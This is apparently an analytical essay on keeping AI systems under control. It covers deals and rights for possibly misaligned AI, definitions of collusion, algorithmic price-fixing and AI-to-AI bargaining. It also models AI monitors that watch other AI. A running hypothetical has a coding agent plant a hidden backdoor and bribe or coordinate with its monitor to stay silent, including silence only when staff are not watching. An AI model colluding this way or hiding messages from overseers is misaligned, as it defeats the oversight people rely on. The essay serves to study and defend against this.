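The company whose honesty is in question is also the one that teaches the model which text to trust. A dishonest company could teach it the wrong string, or use the right one to lie once when the stakes were high enough. A company that expects to make many more deals has a reason not to do this, because exposure would ruin the credibility of its later offers, but that reason is weakest in the last deal before the danger passes.

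In other schemes, the company does not control the payment. AI systems cannot sign contracts or sue, so in the Redwood Research proposal the foundation's trustees act for them, and the AI has to trust the trustees more than the company. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a variant suggested by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which the company promises the money to particular people, who in turn promise the AI to use it on the AI's behalf. A court could make the company pay those people, because their agreement would be an ordinary contract between humans, but their promise to the AI would depend on their character. Nardo now thinks their character matters more than the legal mechanism. One reader proposed having an escrow agent hold the money while the trusted people decide only whether the AI has met the conditions, so that they would not be tempted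 to keep the money.

A deal does not help if the AI cannot tell whether the contract exists. Nardo thinks whether it can tell depends on how much of the world it can see. A company could easily fake an email from a well-known person to a model that reads only filtered text. Faking a video call with that person would be much harder if the model could move freely around the internet. But a model with that much freedom is also harder to monitor, so humans would be less able to check the promises it makes in return.

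Another reader, Stephen Fowler, objected to the whole approach. He feared that if bargaining with misaligned systems became normal, individual researchers would start to negotiate on their own, and that a sense of obligation to an AI would give it another way to manipulate people. Deals meant to prevent collusion among AI systems would then divide the humans instead.

Deals that both sides complete at once need far less trust, because neither side depends on what the other does later. For example, the monitor could show the staff a hidden entrance and prove that it works, and that same afternoon the staff could run a computation the monitor had asked for. Such deals suit things people can check immediately, such as a security flaw or a skill the system had been hiding. They don't suit a year of honest safety research or a promise not to take over, which people may be unable to check until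 much later.

Rewarding an AI system with money or unsupervised computing time could help it gain power. Computing time reserved for a puzzle the system enjoys is a less risky reward, because it is gone once used.

Once a system has received everything due to it under a quick deal, it has no further reason to stay on the human side. Money that trustees hold back gives it a stake in a future where humans are in control, but then it has to trust people to pay when they need its help least. A company could do both, paying small amounts at once to build a record of keeping its promises and leaving a larger sum with trustees. The arrangement would still fail if the system became strong enough to expect more from a takeover than from the money held in trust.

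### What one developer has promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and records its preferences, including any about future models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, and Anthropic decided to act on some of the model's wishes. Anthropic repeats the commitment to keep weights in *Model deprecations*, its current list of active and retired models, and adds that it hopes to make past models available again.

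Anthropic's commitments to its models have limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company does not promise to follow its models' preferences in every case, and that the special treatment of Opus 3, which included a blog, sets no rule for later models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, passes on the criticism that the commitment lasts only as long as the company, so what happens to the models depends on whether Anthropic survives. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if it doesn't.

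Storing weights costs Anthropic little, so a model has some reason to believe the company's promise to keep them. But Anthropic makes this promise to all its models, whatever they do. If the software company's staff did the same, they would preserve both the coding agent that planted the hidden entrance and the monitor that reported it. The monitor would have less to fear from admitting that it was misaligned, but also from being caught. The promise makes peace with humans a little more attractive without rewarding a system for siding with them. Storing weights also makes it possible to give a model what it is owed long after its retirement.

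### Rights to trade and own property

A deal is a single exchange. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to make exchange between humans and AI systems permanent by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The law already gives corporations these rights without deciding whether corporations are conscious.

The argument starts with a single confrontation between humans and misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability. Each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by humans. The payoffs assigned to these choices are illustrative.

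| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the monitor and the coding agent faced when choosing between silence and reporting. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

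A right not to be deleted could solve this only if there were enough value for both sides to share. Humans would still make AI systems work for them, but would treat them well enough that obeying was better for them than fighting. In the model, a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, which humans would instead divide with the AI systems. A split of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI systems works, because the AI systems get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no split gives both sides enough. Salib and Goldstein add that humans would always be tempted to take such a right back, because every improvement in the AI systems' treatment leaves less for humans.

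A contract not to attack would fail as well, since no court could punish the winner. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if it never received the computing time. In the model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks, which ends the game and gives the attacker 5,000. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so two sides that expect to trade at least that many times do better by not attacking.

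This sum treats a trade in the distant future as worth the same as one today. If future trades are discounted, more trades can make up for it only when the discount is very small, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were required. If each trade counts for 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per trade. That is possible, since AI systems might make thousands of trades a day, but it would be hard to achieve if either side thought the relationship had a real chance of breaking down each month.

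Even when trade is valuable, a side that expects an attack should still attack first, so each side also needs some confidence in the other for peace to hold. Suppose each side chooses once, either to attack or to trade from then on. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only when it is about 99.9 percent sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs only a better than even chance, and at 10,000, a chance of one in six. This is why Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans would be giving up control they could easily have kept, which would be a believable sign that they meant to trade.

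Some evidence supports the idea that trade prevents violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a side that was about to stop needing the other.

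### When the AI could do better by leaving

One advantage of trade over a fixed payment is that an AI system's gains from trade may grow with its abilities, through the comparative advantage that Noah Smith describes. A fixed promise of 2 percent becomes less attractive as the system's chance of taking everything improves.

That works only while the system needs something people supply for less than they cost, which is Mohseni's condition. Salib and Goldstein think the condition could hold long after AI systems are better than people at every task if the systems are short of advanced chips, which people do not need to live. They do not think it could if the systems are short of energy, which people also need.

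The peace could collapse well before trade stopped being worthwhile. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each does better by attacking at that point, for a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3. Knowing this, each has a reason to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end. An AI system that could predict when robots would replace its last human workers would face something close to a fixed end, and so would humans who read the same forecasts.

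A monitor that can own property could use it to leave the human side. It might save its earnings, rent computers that the staff cannot inspect, and eventually buy everything it used to get from them. Salib and Goldstein reply that, without rights, a system strong enough to threaten people would attack almost at once, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. They accept that the delay would be disastrous if the system used it to become unbeatable. But their claim that it would otherwise attack at once depends on the payoffs in their table, and they note that other payoffs are possible. If the system would have waited even without rights, giving it money makes things worse.

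To keep AI systems from buying their way to dominance, Salib and Goldstein would forbid the systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Owning property makes such penalties possible, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose from a fine. Yet the fines rely on the same courts and police as the rights do, and a system would have least to fear from fines when it had the most money. Salib and Goldstein would therefore also have humans keep some means of hurting a stronger opponent, such as an imperfect off-switch or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. These measures would make it more dangerous for a system to leave the human side, but they would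 not add to the benefits of staying.

The model also has only one human player. A company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps all the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. The company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would rather trade. Salib and Goldstein rely on the law to restrain the company, since judges and police would enforce the AI's rights against it. That could work within one country, but a company elsewhere could keep treating its systems as property. An AI system with money could also hire some people to help it against the rest, just as the electricity buyer paid one supplier to stop cooperating with the others.

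Salib and Goldstein think it may be realistic to treat AI systems as a single player, because copies with the same goals could coordinate. Partly for this reason, they would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely. If the systems are separate players, however, a right to make contracts lets them deal with each other as well as with people. No court would enforce a plot between the monitor and the coding agent, and no court would be left to enforce their agreement after a takeover, so the weaker system would still have to fear the stronger. But the two could lawfully pool their savings, buy from each other and own a business together, and in time the monitor might earn more from the coding agent than from the staff it was supposed to protect.

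## Whether AI systems can learn to cooperate without learning to collude

An AI system's cooperative skills raise the same difficulty as a right to make contracts, because the monitor could use them with the coding agent as well as with the staff. Developers want agents that share work, keep promises and settle disputes. Whether they can train such agents without making them better at colluding depends partly on what counts as collusion, which researchers disagree about.

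### What counts as collusion

In everyday use, collusion is a secret agreement. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination in which agents depart from the designer's rules and benefit at the expense of others, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has almost the same definition. Both include tacit coordination, in which the agents never communicate directly. This fits poorly with the secrecy requirement, because agents can coordinate tacitly by watching and imitating each other in public.

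The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, which lists research the foundation would like to fund, defines collusion as undesired cooperation. This definition covers open plots as well as secret ones, but it leaves unclear whose wishes count. The coding agent would not want the monitor to cooperate with the staff, so if the agent's wishes counted, that cooperation would be collusion too.

In 2023 Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition based on harm to a victim. It doesn't require secrecy, because open collusion does the same damage, or intention, because they did not want to assume that AI systems have intentions. Two or more agents collude if each of them is better off, and each victim worse off, than under some other way they could all have behaved. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) object that applying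 this definition requires knowing what each agent wants, and language models may not have consistent wants. The attack on Hugging Face would have been just as harmful if the agents had gained nothing from it. Rose and colleagues instead define collusion as what happens when members of a group have communicated, even indirectly, and then act in ways that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. They would prefer to show that the messages caused the harm, but that would mean rerunning events without the messages, so they accept a correlation between the two.

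The table applies these definitions to five cases.

| Case | Secret agreement | Undesired cooperation | Joint gain at a victim's expense | Communication, then harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reports the coding agent to the staff | Only if they hide the arrangement from the coding agent | Not from the staff's point of view | Yes, with the coding agent as victim | No |
| The monitor reads the coding agent's offer and lets the change through | Only if it accepts the offer | Yes, if silence is cooperation | Only if the monitor gains | Yes |
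| Copies of the monitor make the same mistake without communicating | No | No | Only if the copies gain | No |
| Agents plan an attack on a message board they do not hide | No | Yes | Only if the agents gain | Yes |
| Friends plan a surprise party | Yes | No, unless the guest hates parties | No | No |

If collusion is defined as secret cooperation, the definition includes the party planners but not the agents on the message board. If it is defined as cooperation that harms someone, it includes the staff and their honest monitor. Defining it as cooperation against the interests of the humans the systems should be serving excludes the party planners and the honest monitor, and still covers the agents on the message board. But applying that definition requires knowing what those interests are, and a monitor that stays silent is still a borderline case.

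Copies of a model that share a mistake are the hardest case in practice, because their conduct can look exactly like collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems, because systems with similar training data will often act alike without coordinating. Rewarding systems for reporting collusion can break it up, but copies that share an honest mistake have nothing to report. In that case, the staff would do better to add a different model.

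Measuring who gained may help to separate cooperation from collusion. In *Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave agents team tasks, such as dividing the work on a software project, for which they could calculate the best joint result. They then measured *regret*, the amount by which the agents' choices fell short of that result. Suppose the best division is worth 100 to the project and gives two of the agents 40 between them. If the project gets only 90 while those two get 46, they may have steered the work to their own advantage. If those two get 36 instead, a shared mistake is more likely.

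### Lessons from price-fixing

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms agree on prices, from tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high by watching and matching each other. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at the competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one week, and then both earn 6 a week until the price war ends. The undercutting seller gains 5 once and loses 4 each week of the war, so undercutting is unprofitable if the war lasts two weeks or more.

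*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which two simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high using only their own record of profits. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites research in which high prices arose among programs that could not punish each other. One explanation is that programs learning alongside each other make correlated errors about how much each price would earn, so customers overpay even though nothing stops either program from undercutting the other. Similarly, staff who rely on several copies of the same monitor can lose their protection if every copy overlooks the same flaw.

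The distinction matters in law because competition law generally prohibits agreements. In the American case of Topkins, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote software to carry out the agreement, so the case was easy. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that programs that choose pricing rules without human intervention do not violate the main American law against price-fixing. He proposed making their collusion unlawful and identifying it by looking for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that programs can sustain high prices indefinitely without any such strategy, so his test would miss some programs that do this.

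Others think existing law can cover these cases. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between companies do not apply to algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) traces the agreement to the designers, because the programs it studies keep prices high only if someone has coordinated their parameters for that purpose. If the same is true of AI agents, people could prevent some collusion by having separate teams configure the coding agent and the monitor.

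### Four abilities that support both kinds of agreement

The cooperative AI research programme aims to help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) organised it around four abilities: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. The monitor could use each of these abilities to keep an agreement with the staff or one that excludes them.

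Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A self-driving car, for example, needs to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it. If the staff understood the monitor, they could offer it something it valued, and a monitor that understood the staff would know which faults they wanted to hear about. But the coding agent could use the same ability to work out which monitors would accept an offer and the least they would accept. Dafoe and colleagues add that knowing someone's weaknesses also makes it easier to coerce them.

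Better communication would let the monitor explain a hidden entrance in terms the staff could check. It would also let the monitor bargain with the coding agent, possibly in messages the staff could not follow. An AI system that learns to send messages others will believe even when their interests partly conflict may also learn to deceive them.

Whenever one party has to act first, it needs a commitment from the other. A driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not stay in front. Dafoe and colleagues list several devices that make such promises believable, including reputations, trusted third parties, contracts and secure hardware. These could let the staff and the monitor trust each other to exchange reports for rewards, but they could also let the monitor and the coding agent trust each other to stay silent. They also make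 threats more believable.

Institutions are the norms and rules that govern how the parties deal with each other, from informal customs to courts. They often arise without anyone designing them. Early on, people who shared files online refused to share with those who gave nothing back, and file-sharing networks later built that rule into their software. An institution that paid AI systems for accurate reports would support a human-AI coalition. But the agents at OpenAI had begun to build their own institution by agreeing on words for claiming and vetoing jobs.

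Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when students share exam answers or bidders rig an auction. They nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability tend to make most parties better off. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as neither chess player gains an edge when both train harder. In biology and history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones.

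This reasoning is less reassuring if humans may be the outsiders. If the humans had 5 units of power, the AI systems had 4 and 3, and all three learned to make binding promises, any two of them could shut out the third. If each pair were equally likely to form and divided the prize in proportion to power, the humans' average share would fall only from 42 to 39 percent, but they would have a one in three chance of getting nothing. Both AI systems' average shares would rise slightly. Humans can therefore end up worse off even if they learn as much as the AI systems do.

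### Whether training can separate cooperation from collusion

After the July incident, some AI safety researchers argued that collusion is just cooperation that people dislike, and that training agents to cooperate will tend to make them collude. Developers reward agents for completing large tasks together, which teaches them to divide work, rely on each other and pursue the group's success. These agents will probably do the same when the group's success requires something people don't want.

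Wanted and unwanted cooperation can look very similar. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The agents at OpenAI organised themselves in much the same way without being asked. Human agreements can be just as hard to tell apart. Companies that agree to keep prices high and AI companies that agree to slow down dangerous research are both agreeing to compete less, and people object to the price agreement because of its consequences.

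This is a strong argument that developers cannot remove the *ability* to collude without losing useful teamwork, but a weaker one that they cannot remove the *inclination*. A program that erases a user's own files can be nearly identical to one that erases a stranger's, yet developers train models to write the first and refuse the second, with some success. The difference is permission, which a model can learn to ask about. But permission may be hard to see from inside a group of agents. An agent that is assigned work in a message has to know whether the sender had the authority to assign it, and agents trained to accept work from one another may not check.

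Researchers can study AI systems' ability to collude separately from their inclination to do so. They could train some systems to coordinate as well as possible and test which safeguards still stop them. They could also vary the conditions in which ordinary agents work, such as task difficulty or the number of agents sharing a channel, to learn when unwanted groups form. In July, fixing the impossible tasks might have helped as much as changing the agents' attitude to each other.

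### A rule of openness toward humans

One reply is that openness separates cooperation from collusion. Agents working honestly on a large program would be happy to tell an outsider what they were doing, while the coding agent would not want the staff to read its offer. Developers could therefore train agents to cooperate only in ways they disclose to the responsible humans. Developers have taught models to refuse some kinds of work, such as certain research on viruses, without first solving the whole problem of giving AI systems the right goals. A rule requiring openness is also easier to check than a rule against harm, because the staff can establish whether an agent mentioned a message board without deciding whether the board was harmful.

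A ban on secrecy would probably not have prevented the July attack, because the agents made little effort to hide from people. The rule would have to require agents to report to people. But agents that reported everything would send the staff more messages than they could read. A list of things to report would leave out whatever its writers had not foreseen. If agents had to report anything surprising, they would have to judge what people would find surprising, and a misaligned agent could use that discretion to withhold information.

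A rule against secret cooperation between AI systems must also specify which humans should know about the cooperation. An agent that negotiates for a buyer should not tell the seller the buyer's highest price. A company that hires someone to test its defences may not want its own security staff to know in advance, and a model that treated all secret cooperation as collusion might refuse to help with the test. A workable rule would let agents keep secrets from other parties but never from the people who oversee them. It would not cover cases where those people are themselves cheating someone.

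Finally, agents can coordinate without putting it into words. Rose and colleagues tested their methods in settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one, the agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may also be unaware that it is colluding. Such an agent could answer every question honestly and disclose nothing. Openness therefore works best against collusion that agents have to discuss.

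### Bargaining that leaves humans out

Even fully open agents might reach agreements in which people have no say. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AI systems could do this. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI.

Two systems, Alice and Bob, want to divide a resource. Each eventually commits to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can take account of the other side's program, as in a program equilibrium, but DiGiovanni does not assume that the two choose simultaneously or reach an equilibrium. Before the programs are final, each system can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The bargaining phase begins once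 each knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each carries out its plan for disagreement.

In one example, Alice and Bob must divide a resource. Alice demands all of it if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and they fight if they disagree. If Bob's program accepts any demand to avoid a fight, Alice gets everything. If Bob has the same program as Alice, they can split the resource equally. If Bob has already committed to demanding 70 percent, they fight. Committing to a high demand is therefore useful only if the other side learns about it in time and has not made a similar commitment.

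DiGiovanni counts a commitment as credible if the agents that need to believe it can do so, and those agents need not include a person. Two AI systems might check each other's commitments with tools for reading their internals, or through a server both trust, while people saw only the result. Yet people would have a large stake in the outcome. His examples of what AI systems might bargain over include the division of computing power and the goals of a successor they train together. A program might also depend on whether a third party is watching, so the monitor could promise the coding agent that it will stay silent only when the staff are not looking.

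The model also leaves out strategic choices by developers. DiGiovanni states this simplification, along with the assumptions that only two agents interact at a time and that every commitment is fully credible. The omission matters for coalitions because developers can act before either AI system does. They could train the monitor to report every offer, and they could publish that rule in the monitor's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. If the coding agent believed the training had worked, it would have no reason to make an offer.

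Closing a communication channel could also help. DiGiovanni explains that Alice might refuse to learn what Bob has committed to, so that he gains nothing by committing to a high demand. This is risky between equals because Bob may do the same. The staff could close the channel for the monitor by giving it the code to check but none of the coding agent's messages. The coding agent would then have to hide its offer in the code.

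### Agreements that favour the human side

Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Their candidates include contracts that bind several parties, trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what someone observed. All of these could also help two AI systems cooperate against people. A human-AI coalition therefore needs a stricter test. A measure should make the staff's agreement with the monitor easier to keep without doing the same for the monitor's agreement with the coding agent.

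Commitments that humans can check can support cooperation without supporting collusion, if the AI systems cannot use the same check on each other. Suppose an AI monitor reviews a coding agent's work for human staff, and secure hardware records everything the monitor approves or reports. If only the staff can read the record, the monitor can prove to them that it kept its promise to report, but it cannot prove to the coding agent that it stayed silent. If every agent can read the record, the monitor can prove either one. The same applies to tools for inspecting a model's internals. The monitor also needs a way to check on the staff, such as a separate record of the rewards they have paid. The staff could let the monitor read that record without helping the coding agent check whether the monitor stayed silent.

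If humans held a veto, an institution would carry out agreements between AI systems only after a person approved them. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that humans be able to freeze a group of agents at once, and that the people who train agents for performance not control the tests for collusion. A veto works best against collusion that involves payment. If the staff control every account and every grant of computing power, the coding agent cannot easily pay the monitor, so its promises are worth less. But the monitor can stay silent without anyone's approval, and it would not need an account if it would accept shared access to the company's servers as its reward.

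Forbidden agreements are also hard to deter when there are too many agreements to check. Suppose agents make a million agreements a day and people can examine a thousand of them at random. An agent that expects to gain one unit from a forbidden agreement has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, so only a penalty above 1,000 units would deter it. If automatic screening raised that chance to one in ten, a penalty above 10 units would be enough, but people would then depend on the screening system.

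A third kind of measure protects a system that breaks with the others. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee for markets in which programs set prices. A platform promises to cover the losses of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers retaliate. In the example of the two sellers, the one that undercuts still gains 5 in the first week and no longer loses anything in the price war. Each seller then wants to be first, prices fall to the competitive level, and in theory the platform never has to pay. The staff could similarly promise to protect the monitor from any retaliation by the coding agent for a report. This favours the human side because it weakens only the agreement between the AI systems.

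Rewarding agents for reporting or confessing collusion works only where they keep colluding because they fear punishment, so it would do nothing about correlated mistakes or a monitor that was simply lenient toward its colleagues. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. The reward therefore has to be large enough to break up a plot but too small to make staging one worthwhile.

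It is harder to make reputation favor cooperation with humans, because any partner, human or AI, would want to work with a system known for keeping its word. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they cannot form stable partnerships. If only the staff knew who was behind each name, the monitor could build a track record with them but not with the coding agent. Pseudonyms would also hamper honest teamwork, because agents that review each other's findings on a shared forum do better work if they can learn whose findings to trust.

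## AI systems as monitors of other AI systems

A good record with the staff gives the monitor something to lose, but the coding agent can still try to offer it more than the staff do. Employers have the same problem with inspectors and auditors. The economist Jean Tirole analysed it in 1986 with a model in which a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. The agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Here, the staff are the principal, the coding agent is the agent, and the monitor is the supervisor.

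Boston College's *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe Enough* describes a project that, like Drexler's design, depends on AI advisers choosing not to collude. Tirole's model gives an idea of what the people who depend on that choice would have to give up for it.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose keeping the hidden entrance secret is worth 100 to the coding agent. The agent would give up to that much for the monitor's silence, but some of the value is lost because the agent has to conceal the payment and the monitor may not want what the agent has. If 60 percent gets through, the best possible bribe is worth 60 to the monitor. A monitor that cares only about its own gain will then report the entrance if the staff pay more than 60 for doing so. The staff pay only when the monitor finds something, so if one change in ten thousand contains a hidden entrance, a reward of 61 costs them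 less than 0.01 per change on average.

Punishing monitors that stay silent reduces the reward needed to get them to report. If the staff later catch a silent monitor one time in five, and the penalty is 100, the monitor can expect to lose 20 by staying silent, so a reward above 40 is enough. The staff can also reduce what the coding agent has at stake. Suppose the entrance is worth 40 to the agent and avoiding deletion is worth the other 60. If the staff promise to store any system they catch instead of deleting it, secrecy is worth only 40 to the agent, and its best bribe falls to 24. But the agent would then also have less to fear from planting an entrance.

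Adding monitors helps if the agent has to bribe all of them. If three monitors read every change, an agent with 60 to spend can offer each of them only 20, so a reward just above 20 is enough to get a report. Drexler's condition that one defection should ruin a plot therefore reduces the reward the staff must offer, as well as making collusion harder. This reduction depends on the agent having to divide the bribe among the monitors. The agent could instead give all three a password to the company's servers without making it less valuable to any of them. If access is worth 60 to each monitor, the staff must still offer more than 60, and more again if the monitors doubt that the staff will pay.

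Tirole assumed that the supervisor could hide evidence but not forge it. If the monitor could forge evidence, a reward of 61 would give it an incentive to invent faults. The assumption fits a report of a hidden entrance well, because the staff can try the entrance and see whether it opens, but it doesn't fit a warning that the coding agent seems to be planning something. If the staff reward only what they can verify, they will hear fewer of the early suspicions that might have been most useful to them.

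### Monitors that need no bribe

A monitor that shares the coding agent's goals may keep quiet without a bribe. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the agent's gains relative to its own. If *w* is 0.8, keeping the secret is worth 80 to the monitor even if the agent keeps everything. A bribe would leave both worse off, since 40 percent of it would be lost. The staff have to offer more than 80 to get the monitor to report, or more than 100 if *w* is 1. If *w* is below 0.6, the agent does better by paying a bribe, and the staff still have to offer more than 60.

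If a monitor shares the goals of the system it watches, blocking payments between them does not help, and staff may find no suspicious messages because the two systems have nothing to negotiate. Copies of one model seem the most likely to share goals, but identical training does not guarantee that they will. If each copy pursues a good score on its own task, a copy assigned to find faults has a reason to report those in code that another copy wrote.

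A company that uses its AI systems to monitor each other also risks a gradual loss of honest monitors. Mohseni models this with a population of AI variants. An aligned variant leaves a share x_a of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then take a fraction σ of its resources. On average, an aligned variant keeps 1 − x_a and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep, as they would if they could use it to run more copies. Misaligned variants therefore spread whenever σq is less than x_a.

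If the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too, and the model assumes that these detect nothing. Let z be the misaligned share of the population and q₀ the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. The actual rate is then q₀(1 − z), and the two kinds of variant grow equally fast at

z† = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

Misaligned variants die out if their share of the population starts below this tipping point and take over if it starts above. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 percent and a detected variant loses everything, so that x_a is 0.2 and σ is 1. If q₀ is 0.8, the tipping point is 0.75. When half the population is misaligned, monitors catch 40 percent of misaligned variants. Misaligned variants then keep 0.6 on average while aligned ones keep 0.8, so the misaligned share shrinks. When 80 percent is misaligned, monitors catch 16 percent, and misaligned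 variants keep 0.84 on average and spread. Lowering q₀ to 0.25 lowers the tipping point to 0.2.

Mohseni recommends taking monitors from outside the population they watch. The table adds two variations to his model to show how much this could matter. In the third column, half the monitors are equally skilled outsiders that always remain aligned. In the last column, all the monitors are insiders, and misaligned monitors also get aligned systems punished as often as aligned monitors catch misaligned systems.

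| Detection rate with aligned monitors (q₀) | Tipping point, all insiders | Tipping point, half outsiders | Tipping point, insiders with false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | None: misaligned variants always die out | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | None: misaligned variants always die out | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 or less | None: misaligned variants always spread | None: misaligned variants always spread | None: misaligned variants always spread |

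Outside monitors alone can keep misaligned variants from taking over if they catch more than a fifth of them, no matter how many insiders have stopped reporting. Reducing the resources that variants give up to be aligned also helps. If aligned variants gave up only 5 percent of their resources, the tipping point at a detection rate of 0.25 would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

Detection may get worse as AI improves. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path on which AI becomes a thousand times more capable. He assumes that even fully aligned monitors would catch 45 percent of misaligned variants at ten times the starting capability but only 8 percent at a hundred times. Average human well-being fell below its pre-AI level about three quarters of the way along this path when variants did not compete, and 68, 49 or 29 percent of the way along when there was selection among them, depending on how fast the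 selection was.

The assumption about growth fits present AI systems poorly. Developers and customers decide which models to copy, and Mohseni counts a decision to retire a misaligned model as a sanction. The assumption would fit better if AI systems earned money and rented their own computers. But a weaker form of selection could already occur. Programmers finish sooner when a monitor rarely objects, and a company under pressure to release its product may prefer such a monitor without checking why it objects so rarely.

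### Blind spots, negligence and disloyalty

When the monitor approves a change that contains a hidden entrance, the staff need to know why it kept quiet, because the remedies differ.

An AI monitor may share a blind spot with the coding agent it checks or with other monitors, so that it reads the code but misses what the code does. Rewarding the monitor or adding copies of it does not fix this. If one monitor misses 10 percent of backdoors, adding a second that makes independent mistakes reduces the share missed by both to 1 percent, while adding an exact copy may leave it at 10 percent. Adding a related model that misses half of what the first one missed would leave 5 percent. Staff should therefore look for a monitor that makes different mistakes, perhaps one that runs the program instead of reading it, and read some of the code themselves.

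A monitor is negligent if it could have found the entrance but did not check, or if it noticed something odd and left it to someone else. The remedy is to make one monitor responsible for the safety of the whole program, as in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. The staff can also let it contact them directly and require it to record the tests it runs.

A disloyal monitor knows about the entrance and prefers to keep it secret. Giving it responsibility increases its control over what the staff find out, and more skill makes its reassurances more convincing. The staff need measures against disloyalty that change the monitor's choice or reduce their dependence on it, such as rewards, penalties and outside monitors.

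The staff can get some evidence about why the monitor misses faults by planting harmless ones in the code. Suppose it misses 10 of 100. The staff then show it the relevant lines and ask what the code does, and it easily explains 6 but cannot explain the other 4. The 4 look like blind spots, and the 6 look like negligence or disloyalty. The staff can then repeat the test with the monitor explicitly in charge of safety, which should improve its results if it was negligent. They can also add an offer from the coding agent, which should affect the results only if the monitor is willing to change sides.

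These tests are better at exposing disloyalty than at ruling it out. A disloyal monitor might recognise the test and behave well, or pretend not to understand code that it does understand. Accepting a staged offer is important evidence of disloyalty, but a monitor that refuses may be loyal, suspicious or waiting for a better offer.

### Leniency and rewards for whistleblowers

Competition authorities often pardon the first company to confess to a cartel, and Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI systems. The first system to report collusion and hand over its records would escape punishment, and later reports would earn less leniency. Idowu and colleagues give the example of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion. Other members received smaller reductions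 based on when and how much they cooperated.

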